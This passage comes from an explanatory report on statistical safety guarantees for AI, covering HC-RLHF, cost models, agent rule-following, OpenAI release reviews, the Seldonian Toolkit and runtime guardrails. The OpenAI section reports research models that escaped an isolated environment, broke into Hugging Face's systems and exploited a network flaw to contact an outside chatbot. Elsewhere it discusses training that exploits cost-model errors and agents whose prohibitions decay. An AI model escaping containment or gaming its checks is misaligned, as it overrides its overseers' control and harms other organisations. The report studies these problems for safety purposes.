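In June 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian safety test to language models. These models have billions of adjustable numbers, whereas the insulin algorithm chose between 27 regions. Someone also has to read a language model's answers to judge whether they are harmful, while each day's harm in the insulin problem could be measured from a blood-sugar record. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF (high-confidence reinforcement learning from human feedback), builds on a 2023 method called Safe RLHF.

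### Separating help from harm

A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate good answers to instructions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick:

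Pr(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Here the language model is a policy, the prompt is the situation, and the whole answer is a single action.

A single score mixes judgements of helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, one answer might be thorough and well organised, while another might be a refusal that mentions the legal risks. People must decide how much helpfulness should count against harm before they can say which answer is better.

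In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Before ranking, the workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers a higher score, C. Training with the safety labels pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero serves as the threshold between them.

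Dai and colleagues wanted every possible answer to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. During training, a penalty weight rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls otherwise.

The researchers applied Safe RLHF three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. On a set of test prompts that included many designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The answers also became more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight. However, Safe RLHF measures the average cost only on samples from training, and does not bound the probability that the final model will exceed the cost limit on new prompts.

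### How HC-RLHF works

HC-RLHF adds that limit. Its constraint function is

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and τ is the highest acceptable average cost, which can be negative. The algorithm follows the usual Seldonian design. In the safety test, the candidate answers the held-back prompts and the cost model scores the answers. During training, the algorithm makes the candidate as helpful as possible under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint:

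C̄ + K × s ≤ τ

where C̄ is the average cost of recent answers and s is their standard deviation. K has two parts:

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√m

Here B is the number of answers in a training batch, m is the number of held-back prompts, and t and t′ are the usual multipliers from Student's t distribution. The first part allows for the noise in a small batch, and the second is double the margin that the safety test will add. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors of 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

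This makes training much stricter than the test. In the experiments, m was 4,000 and δ was 10%. If B counts all 128 answers that the four processors handled at once, K is about 0.5, so the training target is an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The safety test requires the average to be only about 0.02 standard deviations below it.

The researchers use the usual proof for a safety test and assume that the sample's average cost follows a normal distribution, which makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian by Thomas and colleagues' standard. They also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires costs to have a known range. If a designer capped the costs at −20 and 20, for example, the margin for 4,000 prompts would be about 0.68 points. That seems acceptable, although the guarantee would cover only the capped costs.

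The printed algorithm mistakenly compares the bound on the average cost with zero even when the user has chosen a limit τ below zero. If τ is −12, a model with an average cost of −5 would pass. Subtracting τ from each score before the test fixes this.

Users also need a suitable fallback if they get NSF. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that they might return to the base model, but that could be a poor choice for a language model. Alpaca-7B, the starting point for Safe RLHF, gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts, and a candidate that narrowly failed a safety test would probably give far fewer.

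### Comparisons with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues used both methods to train three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, which have about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, then compared the answers. It judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately on 100 new prompts, and made an overall judgement on a set of prompts about topics such as crime and privacy.

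| Model | What the judge compared | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Overall, safety topics | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall, safety topics | 35% | 45% | 20% |

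The researchers report a similar trend for Qwen2-1.5B but do not give its figures.

HC-RLHF led in every comparison, but the evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. With ties excluded, if the two methods were equally good, a lead as large as those for helpfulness would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure is about 6% with LLaMA3.2-3B and 10% with Qwen2.5-3B.

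The gain in helpfulness is odd, because a stricter limit on harm should, if anything, make a model less helpful. The researchers call the safety constraint the key difference between the two methods, but they also trained HC-RLHF with a different optimisation algorithm from the one Dai and colleagues used, which could explain much of the gain.

HC-RLHF also scored better on the researchers' own reward and cost models. When the cost model classed both methods' answers as safe, the HC-RLHF answer earned the higher reward 70% of the time with LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B. These figures are weaker evidence than the judge's, because the training had optimised for scores from the same reward and cost models.

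### Thirty trials without a failure

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with a τ of 0 and a δ of 10%. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from a larger set. All 30 models had an average cost within the limit on a large set of other prompts.

Thirty trials are barely enough to support the claim. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials.

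A bigger problem is that every candidate passed the safety test, so the failure rate would have been zero without it. The experiment shows that the pessimistic training produced acceptable models at this limit, but it provides no evidence that the test rejects unacceptable ones. More trials of the same kind would not provide that evidence. The researchers would need a limit strict enough for some candidates to exceed it.

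A second experiment used stricter limits. The researchers trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, once with each method at each limit, and checked whether the model's true average cost was acceptable:

| Limit on average cost (τ) | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Over | Over |
| HC-RLHF | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |

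The researchers acknowledge that one trial per limit cannot establish a failure rate, but the pattern is plausible. Safe RLHF aims for an average cost at the limit, so it can easily end up slightly above a limit that is hard to reach, while HC-RLHF aims lower. A user of Safe RLHF could get some of the same protection by asking for −14 when −12 was needed, but would have to guess the margin and would have no test to confirm the result.

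### A guarantee about a learned score

The guarantee in HC-RLHF concerns the average score from a trained cost model, whereas the guarantee in the student experiments concerned measured facts, such as real grades. The value of the HC-RLHF guarantee therefore depends on what that score means, which is open to doubt for three reasons.

One problem is that the cost model's zero point is arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues left out the part of Safe RLHF's training that uses the safety labels, and trained their cost model only on comparisons between answers. These comparisons depend only on the gap between two costs, so a cost model that added five points to every cost would fit the data equally well. A language model with an average cost of −3 under the original version would pass at a τ of 0, but its average would be 2 under the shifted version and it would fail. The clean record in the 30 trials,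 which used a τ of 0, is therefore hard to interpret as evidence of harmless answers.

A designer could restore the safety labels, or compare the new model's average cost with the current model's, as the insulin constraint compared a new policy with the old one. The comparison would cancel out any constant added to the cost scores.

Costs also don't measure severity. A gap of 5 between the costs of two answers means that people would call the higher-cost answer more harmful about 99% of the time. They might agree just as often that a mild insult is more harmful than a polite reply. Averaging the costs therefore combines degrees of agreement, whereas a user probably cares how much damage the answers could do.

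Finally, the cost model makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. The combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or harmful, and put 70% of pairs of answers in the same order as people did. Suppose a language model gives 1,000 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts, and the cost model classifies 860 of them as harmful. If training removes all 860, the cost model will classify every answer as safe, but 1.4% of the answers will still be harmful. Further training could increase that share, because nothing discourages the kind of harmful answers that the cost model misses.

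Holding back prompts for the test does not help with this, because the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test. Collecting more prompts does not help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Chittepu and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for reward models, where scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

The most direct remedy is to have people label the answers in the safety test, which would take far less work than labelling the training data. If people judged six of 240 randomly chosen answers to be harmful, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 4.9%, low enough to confirm a limit of 5% with a δ of 5%. The guarantee would then depend on the labels. People often disagree about harm, so the user would still have to decide whose judgement counts and how to settle disputes.

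### When good answers hide bad ones

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the average cost can allow rare disasters, as it can with insulin policies, and it can also allow frequent harm. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". If a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, its average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. They also trained a real model whose average cost was already within the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not improve safety further.

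Their solution is to count only costs above zero:

E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

In the two-answer example, this is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer makes up for the unsafe one. The measure is zero only if every answer is safe. Peng and colleagues used it in training and found that the number of unsafe answers fell, including for the model that already satisfied the average limit, but they do not offer a high-confidence guarantee.

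HC-RLHF could use the same measure as its constraint function, or the share of answers with a cost above zero if the cost model has a meaningful zero. But no finite test can confirm that every answer is safe. If all 4,000 answers in a safety test were harmless, a user who set δ to 10% could conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,700 answers was harmful. A chatbot that gave a million answers a day could still give more than 500 harmful ones daily.

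Other work on guarantees for language models, including Conformal Policy Control and CARE, focuses on errors that are easier to count, such as false claims in medical text. These methods avoid a general score for harmfulness, but each method's guarantee covers only the errors it counts.

### Changing prompts and long conversations

Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use. They warn that harmful prompts could become more common after release, or that people could rephrase their requests to evade detection, and they leave both problems to future work.

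This assumption is less likely to hold for a chatbot than for a grade predictor, because some users will search for prompts that produce harmful answers, and can share any they find. A method such as Shifty could allow for a known change in the mix of topics, but not for a type of request that nobody thought of when collecting the prompts.

The experiments also tested only single answers. A limit on the share of harmful answers does not guarantee the same limit for conversations. If 0.5% of answers are harmful, up to 10% of conversations with 20 answers could contain a harmful one. People increasingly use language models as agents, which take many actions in a row with tools such as a command line.

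Companies often control an agent by giving it written rules at the start of its work, instead of using a constraint function. The rules list what the agent must do and must never do. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models to test how well agents keep following such rules. Each agent investigated a simulated software fault and had to follow three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Some of the agents also received long descriptions of extra tools.

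In three of the four models with detailed records, compliance with prohibitions declined during the conversation, while compliance with requirements did not. Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, but it included the required incident number every time. The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected. Across the models, failures increased with the amount of text the agent had to process, while the number of turns by itself made little difference. Repeating the rules during the conversation restored compliance.

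Gamage tested only formatting rules, which a program can check exactly. Gamage argues that security rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords, have the same structure and could decay in the same way, but leaves testing this to a later experiment. Security rules might last longer, because developers train models to avoid serious harms but have no reason to train them to avoid bullet points. Many of the models tested were at least one generation old by late 2026.

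A safety test that uses short conversations could pass an agent that breaks its rules later, and checking only for required items would not reveal the problem. The test should use conversations as long as those in real use and treat each one as a single case, because the answers within a conversation are not independent. A user could then set g to the share of conversations that contain a violation, minus a tolerance.

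### Release reviews at OpenAI

Large AI developers base release decisions on a much wider range of evidence than a single safety test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides model development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. An article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the procedure in detail. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

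Before employees can use a model outside isolated research systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend and how easily they can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. Before a public release, OpenAI evaluates the model further and attacks it with automated tools. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews alerts from internal use.

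OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers safeguards and capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from OpenAI, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four outside organisations that examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models.

The newspaper's description of these reviews includes no failure probability or numerical limit on harm. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, expresses the requirement in words. The company does not deploy a model with a high level of such capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

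OpenAI wants to make this reasoning more systematic by developing safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured arguments that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

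These reviews can lead to a refusal, much as a Seldonian algorithm can return NSF. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's fallback was to keep offering its existing models. The user of a Seldonian algorithm, however, sets the bar as a number before training, so an outsider could check whether a model met it. Without such a number, it is hard to tell whether a later model passed because it was safer or because the reviewers had become more lenient.

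OpenAI could state a failure probability for the evidence it can count. If it replayed 30,000 independent coding sessions and the model never got around a security restriction, it could conclude with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than about one session in 10,000. This assumes that the sessions represent real use and that the model behaves the same way in a replay as it would at work. The figure would be useful, but it would not cover attackers who look for weaknesses, or failures that nobody had thought to count.

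A Seldonian guarantee also does not cover a model's behaviour during training. OpenAI tightened its rules after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 20 September, another model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. No safety test on the finished model could have prevented either incident, because δ applies only to the solution that training returns. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training.

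## What an interface for stating safety requirements must provide

The user of a Seldonian algorithm, unlike OpenAI's reviewers, has to state safety requirements in numbers, and so needs an interface for specifying what to limit and how strictly. The Seldonian Toolkit, from Thomas and colleagues' group, is an attempt to provide one for general use.

### The Seldonian Toolkit

The toolkit that Hoag and colleagues described in 2023 has three parts. Users build constraints in a browser-based graphical interface. A software library called the Engine trains a model and runs the safety test. Another library, Experiments, compares the result with those of other methods.

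A user writes each constraint as a line of text called a constraint string:

`abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0`

PR is the positive rate, the share of people who get the favourable prediction, such as approval for a loan. The vertical bar means "among". The string requires the approval rates of men and women to be within 15 percentage points of each other. In the graphical builder, users make this string by dragging blocks for rates, groups and arithmetic into place, or by editing one of five ready-made fairness constraints. They can add any number of constraints, each with its own failure probability, δ.

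The Engine works with linear models, neural networks and other models that have a fixed set of adjustable numbers. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog* also lists random forests and decision trees as additions. The toolkit's home page, which is probably out of date, says random forests are not supported.

The Experiments library plots three measures against the amount of data: how accurate the solutions are, how often the algorithm returns one, and how often the solutions break the constraint. Hoag and colleagues demonstrate it on invented house prices, with a constraint that predictions must be similarly accurate in two postal areas. Ordinary linear regression always broke the constraint. The Seldonian algorithm never did, but it was less accurate and needed about 1,000 records before it returned a solution.

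Users have to read the three plots together. According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation, the accuracy plot leaves out trials that end in No Solution Found (NSF). An algorithm that returned one good model in 100 trials would look excellent on that plot alone.

There is little evidence of how the toolkit works in use. In 2023, six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts were applying it to different problems and giving feedback. Hoag and colleagues report no test with doctors or hiring managers, the experts they expect to define the constraints. Such a test would be useful because even the graphical builder requires some technical skill. The setup steps in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* are to copy the code from GitHub, install it from a command line and run a web server on the user's own computer. In 2026 the home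 page still lists a version for building, training and evaluating models without programming as a future release.

### How people use fairness tools

Studies of similar tools suggest how people might use a finished interface. *Fairkit-learn* (Johnson and Brun, 2022) describes a tool that trains many models and shows the user only the Pareto-optimal ones, which can't be made fairer without losing accuracy. In an example using data on criminal defendants, the tool trained about 80 models and displayed seven. Accepting an accuracy of 63% instead of 68% raised the fairness score from 45% to 69%. If this score is the ratio used in the 80% rule, even the fairer model breaks the rule.

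Johnson and Brun tested Fairkit-learn with 54 undergraduate and graduate students whose experience of machine learning varied. The students trained models and evaluated their fairness and accuracy using Fairkit-learn, IBM's AI Fairness 360, and scikit-learn, a standard library with no fairness measures. They completed a tutorial and then a set of tasks for each tool. They chose fairer and more accurate models with Fairkit-learn. George Mason University's *Fairkit-learn*, a page about the study, reports that these models were up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they were likely to train with scikit-learn.

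The 67% is a maximum, and scikit-learn is easy to beat. Fairkit-learn also did better than AI Fairness 360, which is a more informative comparison. Fairkit-learn's designers ran the study, and the participants were students in a tutorial, not employers under pressure to fill jobs. Still, the result suggests that people choose better when they can see what they would give up by setting a limit. A Seldonian interface could offer a similar display, as long as it used only the training data and not the records held back for the safety test.

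In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 machine learning practitioners with two to 15 years of experience. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience of fairness methods. All 30 worked through a plan for a hospital that wanted to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days, explaining their decisions aloud. The ten without fairness experience then had a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and did a similar task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

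Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about the fairness of their models. Afterwards they discussed unfair predictions, compared measures and considered remedies. But six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 most experienced took the toolkits at face value. They calculated every available measure without asking what it meant, and called a model satisfactory once certain numbers, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good enough. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits affected how people thought about harms other than unfair predictions.

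The interview may have contributed as much to the newcomers' improvement as the software did, because the researchers had spent the session asking them about harm. One participant made this point. The volunteers were also unpaid and came partly from the toolkits' own online communities, so they probably cared more about fairness than most practitioners do.

Neither study tested a Seldonian interface, but the checkbox problem could easily be worse there. Someone who picks one of five ready-made constraints at random gets a model with a mathematical guarantee, which colleagues may find more persuasive than a row of scores.

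### Guaranteed Safe AI

Constraint strings describe what a model does in cases like those in the records. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want users to be able to state requirements about what happens in the world as a result. Their proposal has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
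- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather, pedestrians and other drivers. The specification would be an ordered set of rules. A backup system would maintain a smaller core set of these rules when conditions fall outside the model.

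Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, and a Seldonian algorithm can be graded the same way. Its world model would be at level 0 out of 5, because its assumptions about the world are implicit in the data. Its constraint function would usually be at level 3 out of 7, because it is a hand-written formula for a limited property. A safety test based on Hoeffding's inequality would be at level 9 out of 10 on the verifier scale, because it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. The bound is sound only if the held-back cases represent future use, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider assumptions like this too strong for the most dangerous systems.

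A world model makes the assumptions visible, but they still have to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.1% probability of error, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only about 37%. Raising it to 95% would require an error probability of about 0.005% per step. Someone has to estimate the per-step probability, presumably from data, which again raises the question of whether the future will resemble the past.

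Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model at all. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. Their third and strongest reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, so it is better to write them down. The argument about dangerous plans is of little use to a hospital or an employer, because a résumé classifier can do harm without predicting anything well.

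### Progress since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds *Safeguarded AI*, the largest programme on this approach in the sources. ARIA's programme page gives the budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as director, and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to use advanced AI in areas such as energy and transport with mathematical safety guarantees.

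AI improved faster than the programme had assumed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a competition to build specialised AI for the programme because general models were likely to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and funded eight cybersecurity projects instead.

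The change makes sense, but it moves the programme towards problems whose requirements are easier to state. "Nobody can log in without the right credentials" is much easier to formalise than "the chatbot never gives harmful advice", which Dalrymple and colleagues use as an example of a hard specification. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

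In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan dated May 2026, Nora Ammann, who took over as director that year, expects AI agents to produce proofs on a much larger scale than people can. People would then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, since a correct proof of the wrong requirement is useless. The plan therefore includes research on tools to help people write specifications, discover what they actually want, and find hidden assumptions, though these tools are still goals. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes related work in which agents learn world models in a form that software can formally analyse.

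Building a world model can take a lot of work. In one earlier ARIA project, for example, a team studying the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and used mathematical models and a library of supply-chain processes to identify where AI could help.

### Rules enforced at run time

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the Grounded Observer framework, which checks each of a model's proposed actions without changing the model. A language model drafts a reply, and a separate program, the observer, compares it with a list of rules before the user sees it. People can change the rules without retraining the model.

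Suppose a rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 when a user is frustrated. The software scores the user's frustration and the reply's empathy from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03. If the rule's tolerance is 0.05, the observer lets the reply through, perhaps with advice for the next one. If the tolerance is 0.01, the model must try again. A reply that scores 0.21 fails at either tolerance. After a set number of attempts, the system can use a fallback from a prepared list.

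The researchers have used the framework in three projects with robots. One robot made small talk. Even when told to chat casually, language models drifted back to giving information and advice, and the observer kept conversations closer to small talk than careful instructions alone did. Another robot helped autistic adults practise conversation at home. Software estimated how many people were in the room and whether they were talking to each other, and skipped any session that would have interrupted them. A third robot spent a month in a school room where distressed children go to calm down. One observer supervised each activity, and another decided when to switch activities or stay silent.

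These deployments show that people can build and run such a system, but Ramnauth and colleagues do not present them as proof that it works better than the alternatives. The framework sets no failure probability, and it can fail without anyone noticing if the software misjudges a person's mood or the list of rules is incomplete.

A designer could measure the first kind of failure by running a Seldonian safety test on the model and observer together. People would label a sample of whole conversations, and the test would bound the share that broke a rule. That share would include violations the observer missed, which are absent from its own records.

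### Stating the harm

The three designs and the user studies suggest that a general interface should let people define harm by formula, by example and by label, because each method compensates for weaknesses in the others.

Even when a formula is precise, people can misjudge what it allows. A lender that approved 10% of men and 1% of women would satisfy the constraint string above, because the rates differ by only nine percentage points, but it would fail the 80% rule. A lender that approved 90% of men and 74% of women would violate the constraint string but satisfy the 80% rule.

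An interface could show users a few invented cases like these and ask which ones they find acceptable. If their answers disagreed with the formula, they would know to change it before training. This check would also catch plain mistakes, such as the misprinted formula for equalized odds in the RobinHood supplement. That formula rejects a perfect classifier and accepts one that guesses by coin toss, and users shown those two cases would notice the error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases on which two possible specifications disagree.

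Letting users label bad outcomes would cover harms that are hard to express as a formula, such as the chess robot breaking a child's finger. Hoag and colleagues write that the toolkit should let users rule out such an event, but their paper describes no way to do so. The University of Massachusetts tutorial on building a Seldonian algorithm starts with the interface that is simplest for the designer, in which the user supplies an unbiased statistical estimator of g. That is too much to ask of most doctors, who could more easily label bad outcomes. Several people should label the same cases, so that they can find disagreements before anyone relies on the result.

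### Limits and failure probabilities

People can only set a sensible tolerance in units they understand. The toolkit meets this requirement for rates, because an employer can picture a gap of 15 percentage points. Translating the limit into numbers of people would still help. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, a gap of 15 points could mean 150 fewer approvals for women.

The main insulin experiment met the requirement less well, because a doctor would find its score of squared shortfalls harder to judge than the number of minutes with low blood sugar. The Grounded Observer's empathy score has the same weakness, because a teacher cannot tell whether 0.50 is a reasonable minimum without reading replies that score above and below it.

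The user also has to choose δ, and the toolkit's wording could mislead them. Hoag and colleagues call δ the "confidence level", as does a comment in the Seldonian Toolkit sample code, although a δ of 0.001 means 99.9% confidence. Another toolkit tutorial uses "confidence" in its ordinary sense and asks for "a confidence of 0.95".

A user who entered 0.95 as δ would accept failure in up to 95% of training runs. With a 5% limit on harm and 1,000 held-back cases, a t-test at that setting would pass a candidate that had caused harm in 60 of them, ten more than the limit allows. An interface could prevent this mistake by asking in plain language, "If 100 hospitals trained a system this way, how many could end up with an unacceptable one?" This wording would also make it harder to confuse δ with the rate of harm to patients.

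Neither of the other designs handles this better. Guaranteed Safe AI includes probabilities, but they hold only relative to its world model, and the Grounded Observer includes no probabilities.

### Refusing, and explaining why

When an algorithm returns NSF, safety depends on what happens next. In the toolkit's tutorial, the Engine returns "NSF" and the programmer has to decide what to do. The interface should prompt the user to name a fallback before training. If records exist, it should also estimate the fallback's rate of harm and warn the user if that rate exceeds the limit.

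The Grounded Observer meets this requirement most fully. Its designers can prepare different fallbacks for different situations, and in the home project the fallback was often to do nothing. Ammann describes a stricter possible application, in which researchers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system.

Users also need to know why the algorithm refused. The toolkit can print a bound for each constraint, which identifies the one that failed but not whether more data would help. The software could estimate this from numbers it already has. Let ĝ be the estimate of g from m held-back cases. If ĝ is above zero, the candidate looks unacceptable, and testing it on more data would probably confirm that. If ĝ is below zero but the margin for error is too wide, the number of cases needed is roughly

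m × (margin / |ĝ|)²

For the candidate that caused 30 harms in 1,000 cases, this gives about 3,750 cases for Hoeffding's inequality, the same as the full calculation. A hospital could then decide whether to wait for more patients, use a tighter bound or keep its current treatment.

Conflicting demands are harder to detect. The software could use the training data to search for a solution that meets each constraint alone, then for one that meets them all. If only the separate searches succeeded, the constraints would probably be in conflict. A poor search or an overly simple model could produce the same result, so the software should report only a suspected conflict. If a user asked for both equal average predictions and equal average errors across groups, the software could detect a conflict directly by comparing the groups' average aptitudes.

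### Assumptions and later checks

After a successful run, the toolkit's sample program prints "True" and the two numbers that define the fitted line. The tutorial explains that the algorithm is only quasi-Seldonian, but a manager who saw only the output would not know this. The paper could add to the confusion because Hoag and colleagues write of "provably guaranteeing" the requirements and give Hoeffding's inequality as their example of a bound.

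Every result should therefore come with a short statement of what the guarantee depends on. The statement should give the bound, the number and source of independent cases used in the test, the changes in conditions that the guarantee does not cover, and the software version. The toolkit's changelog lists a bug, now fixed, that put the wrong sample size into the confidence intervals in some unusual cases. A hospital with an old result would need the version number to check whether the bug might affect that result.

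Guaranteed Safe AI does best here in principle, because its verifier requires a written world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to inspect this model, but acknowledge that accurate models of human behaviour may be impossible to understand.

Written assumptions are most useful if someone checks them after deployment. Ammann's plan includes software that compares new observations with the world model and flags any that do not fit. Hoag and colleagues suggest auditing a model with separate fairness-testing tools as more data arrive, but the toolkit they describe doesn't schedule these audits. An interface could schedule them based on the user's original constraint.

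If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent checks have about a 46% chance of producing at least one. Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. Confidence sequences would prevent repeated checks from inflating the false alarm rate, because they stay valid however often someone looks at the data. The user should also decide in advance which result will switch the system to its fallback, because it is tempting to explain away a bad month.

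### A say for those affected

A company that sets a tolerance for unfair rejections is deciding how much unfairness other people must accept. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of Guaranteed Safe AI says that limits on risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. Ammann lists this as an open research question, and is interested in ways for groups to discuss acceptable risks and in mathematical methods for combining their preferences. The toolkit has no comparable process for group decisions, and Hoag and colleagues expect a domain expert to write the constraints, perhaps with a developer.

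There is modest evidence that discussing fairness with researchers or people from other disciplines improves these choices. In the interviews by Balayn and colleagues, all ten participants who had often had such discussions judged the measures by whether they suited the task. Of the newcomers, 70% looked at every measure without considering what it meant. People who seek out these discussions may already be more thoughtful, so the discussions may not explain all of the difference.

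Ramnauth and colleagues designed their school robot with the school's community, and concluded that staff must be able to audit and override it. Most companies could at least publish each constraint, its tolerance and δ, and the name of whoever chose them. Applicants could then object to specific choices, though they still wouldn't have a vote. If groups disagree about a tolerance, adopting the strictest one might satisfy everybody, but it makes NSF more likely, so the groups would have to agree on the fallback too.

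The table compares how far the three designs meet the requirements.

| Requirement | Seldonian Toolkit | Guaranteed Safe AI | Grounded Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, example or label | Mainly formulas | Formal logic, which can include learned concepts | Rules about measured features |
| Tolerance in the user's units | Yes, for rates | Depends on the specification | Often an abstract score |
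| Failure probability | One for each constraint | Yes, relative to the world model | None |
| Refusal with a fallback | Refusal only | Backup controllers proposed | Both |
| Reasons for refusal | A bound for each constraint | Counterexamples planned | The rule broken, and by how much |
| Disclosure of assumptions | In the documentation | Written into the world model | Discussed by the researchers, not measured |
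| Checks after deployment | Left to other tools | Monitoring planned | Checks every action |
| A say for those affected | None | Research goal | School community helped design one robot |

### Harms that nobody listed

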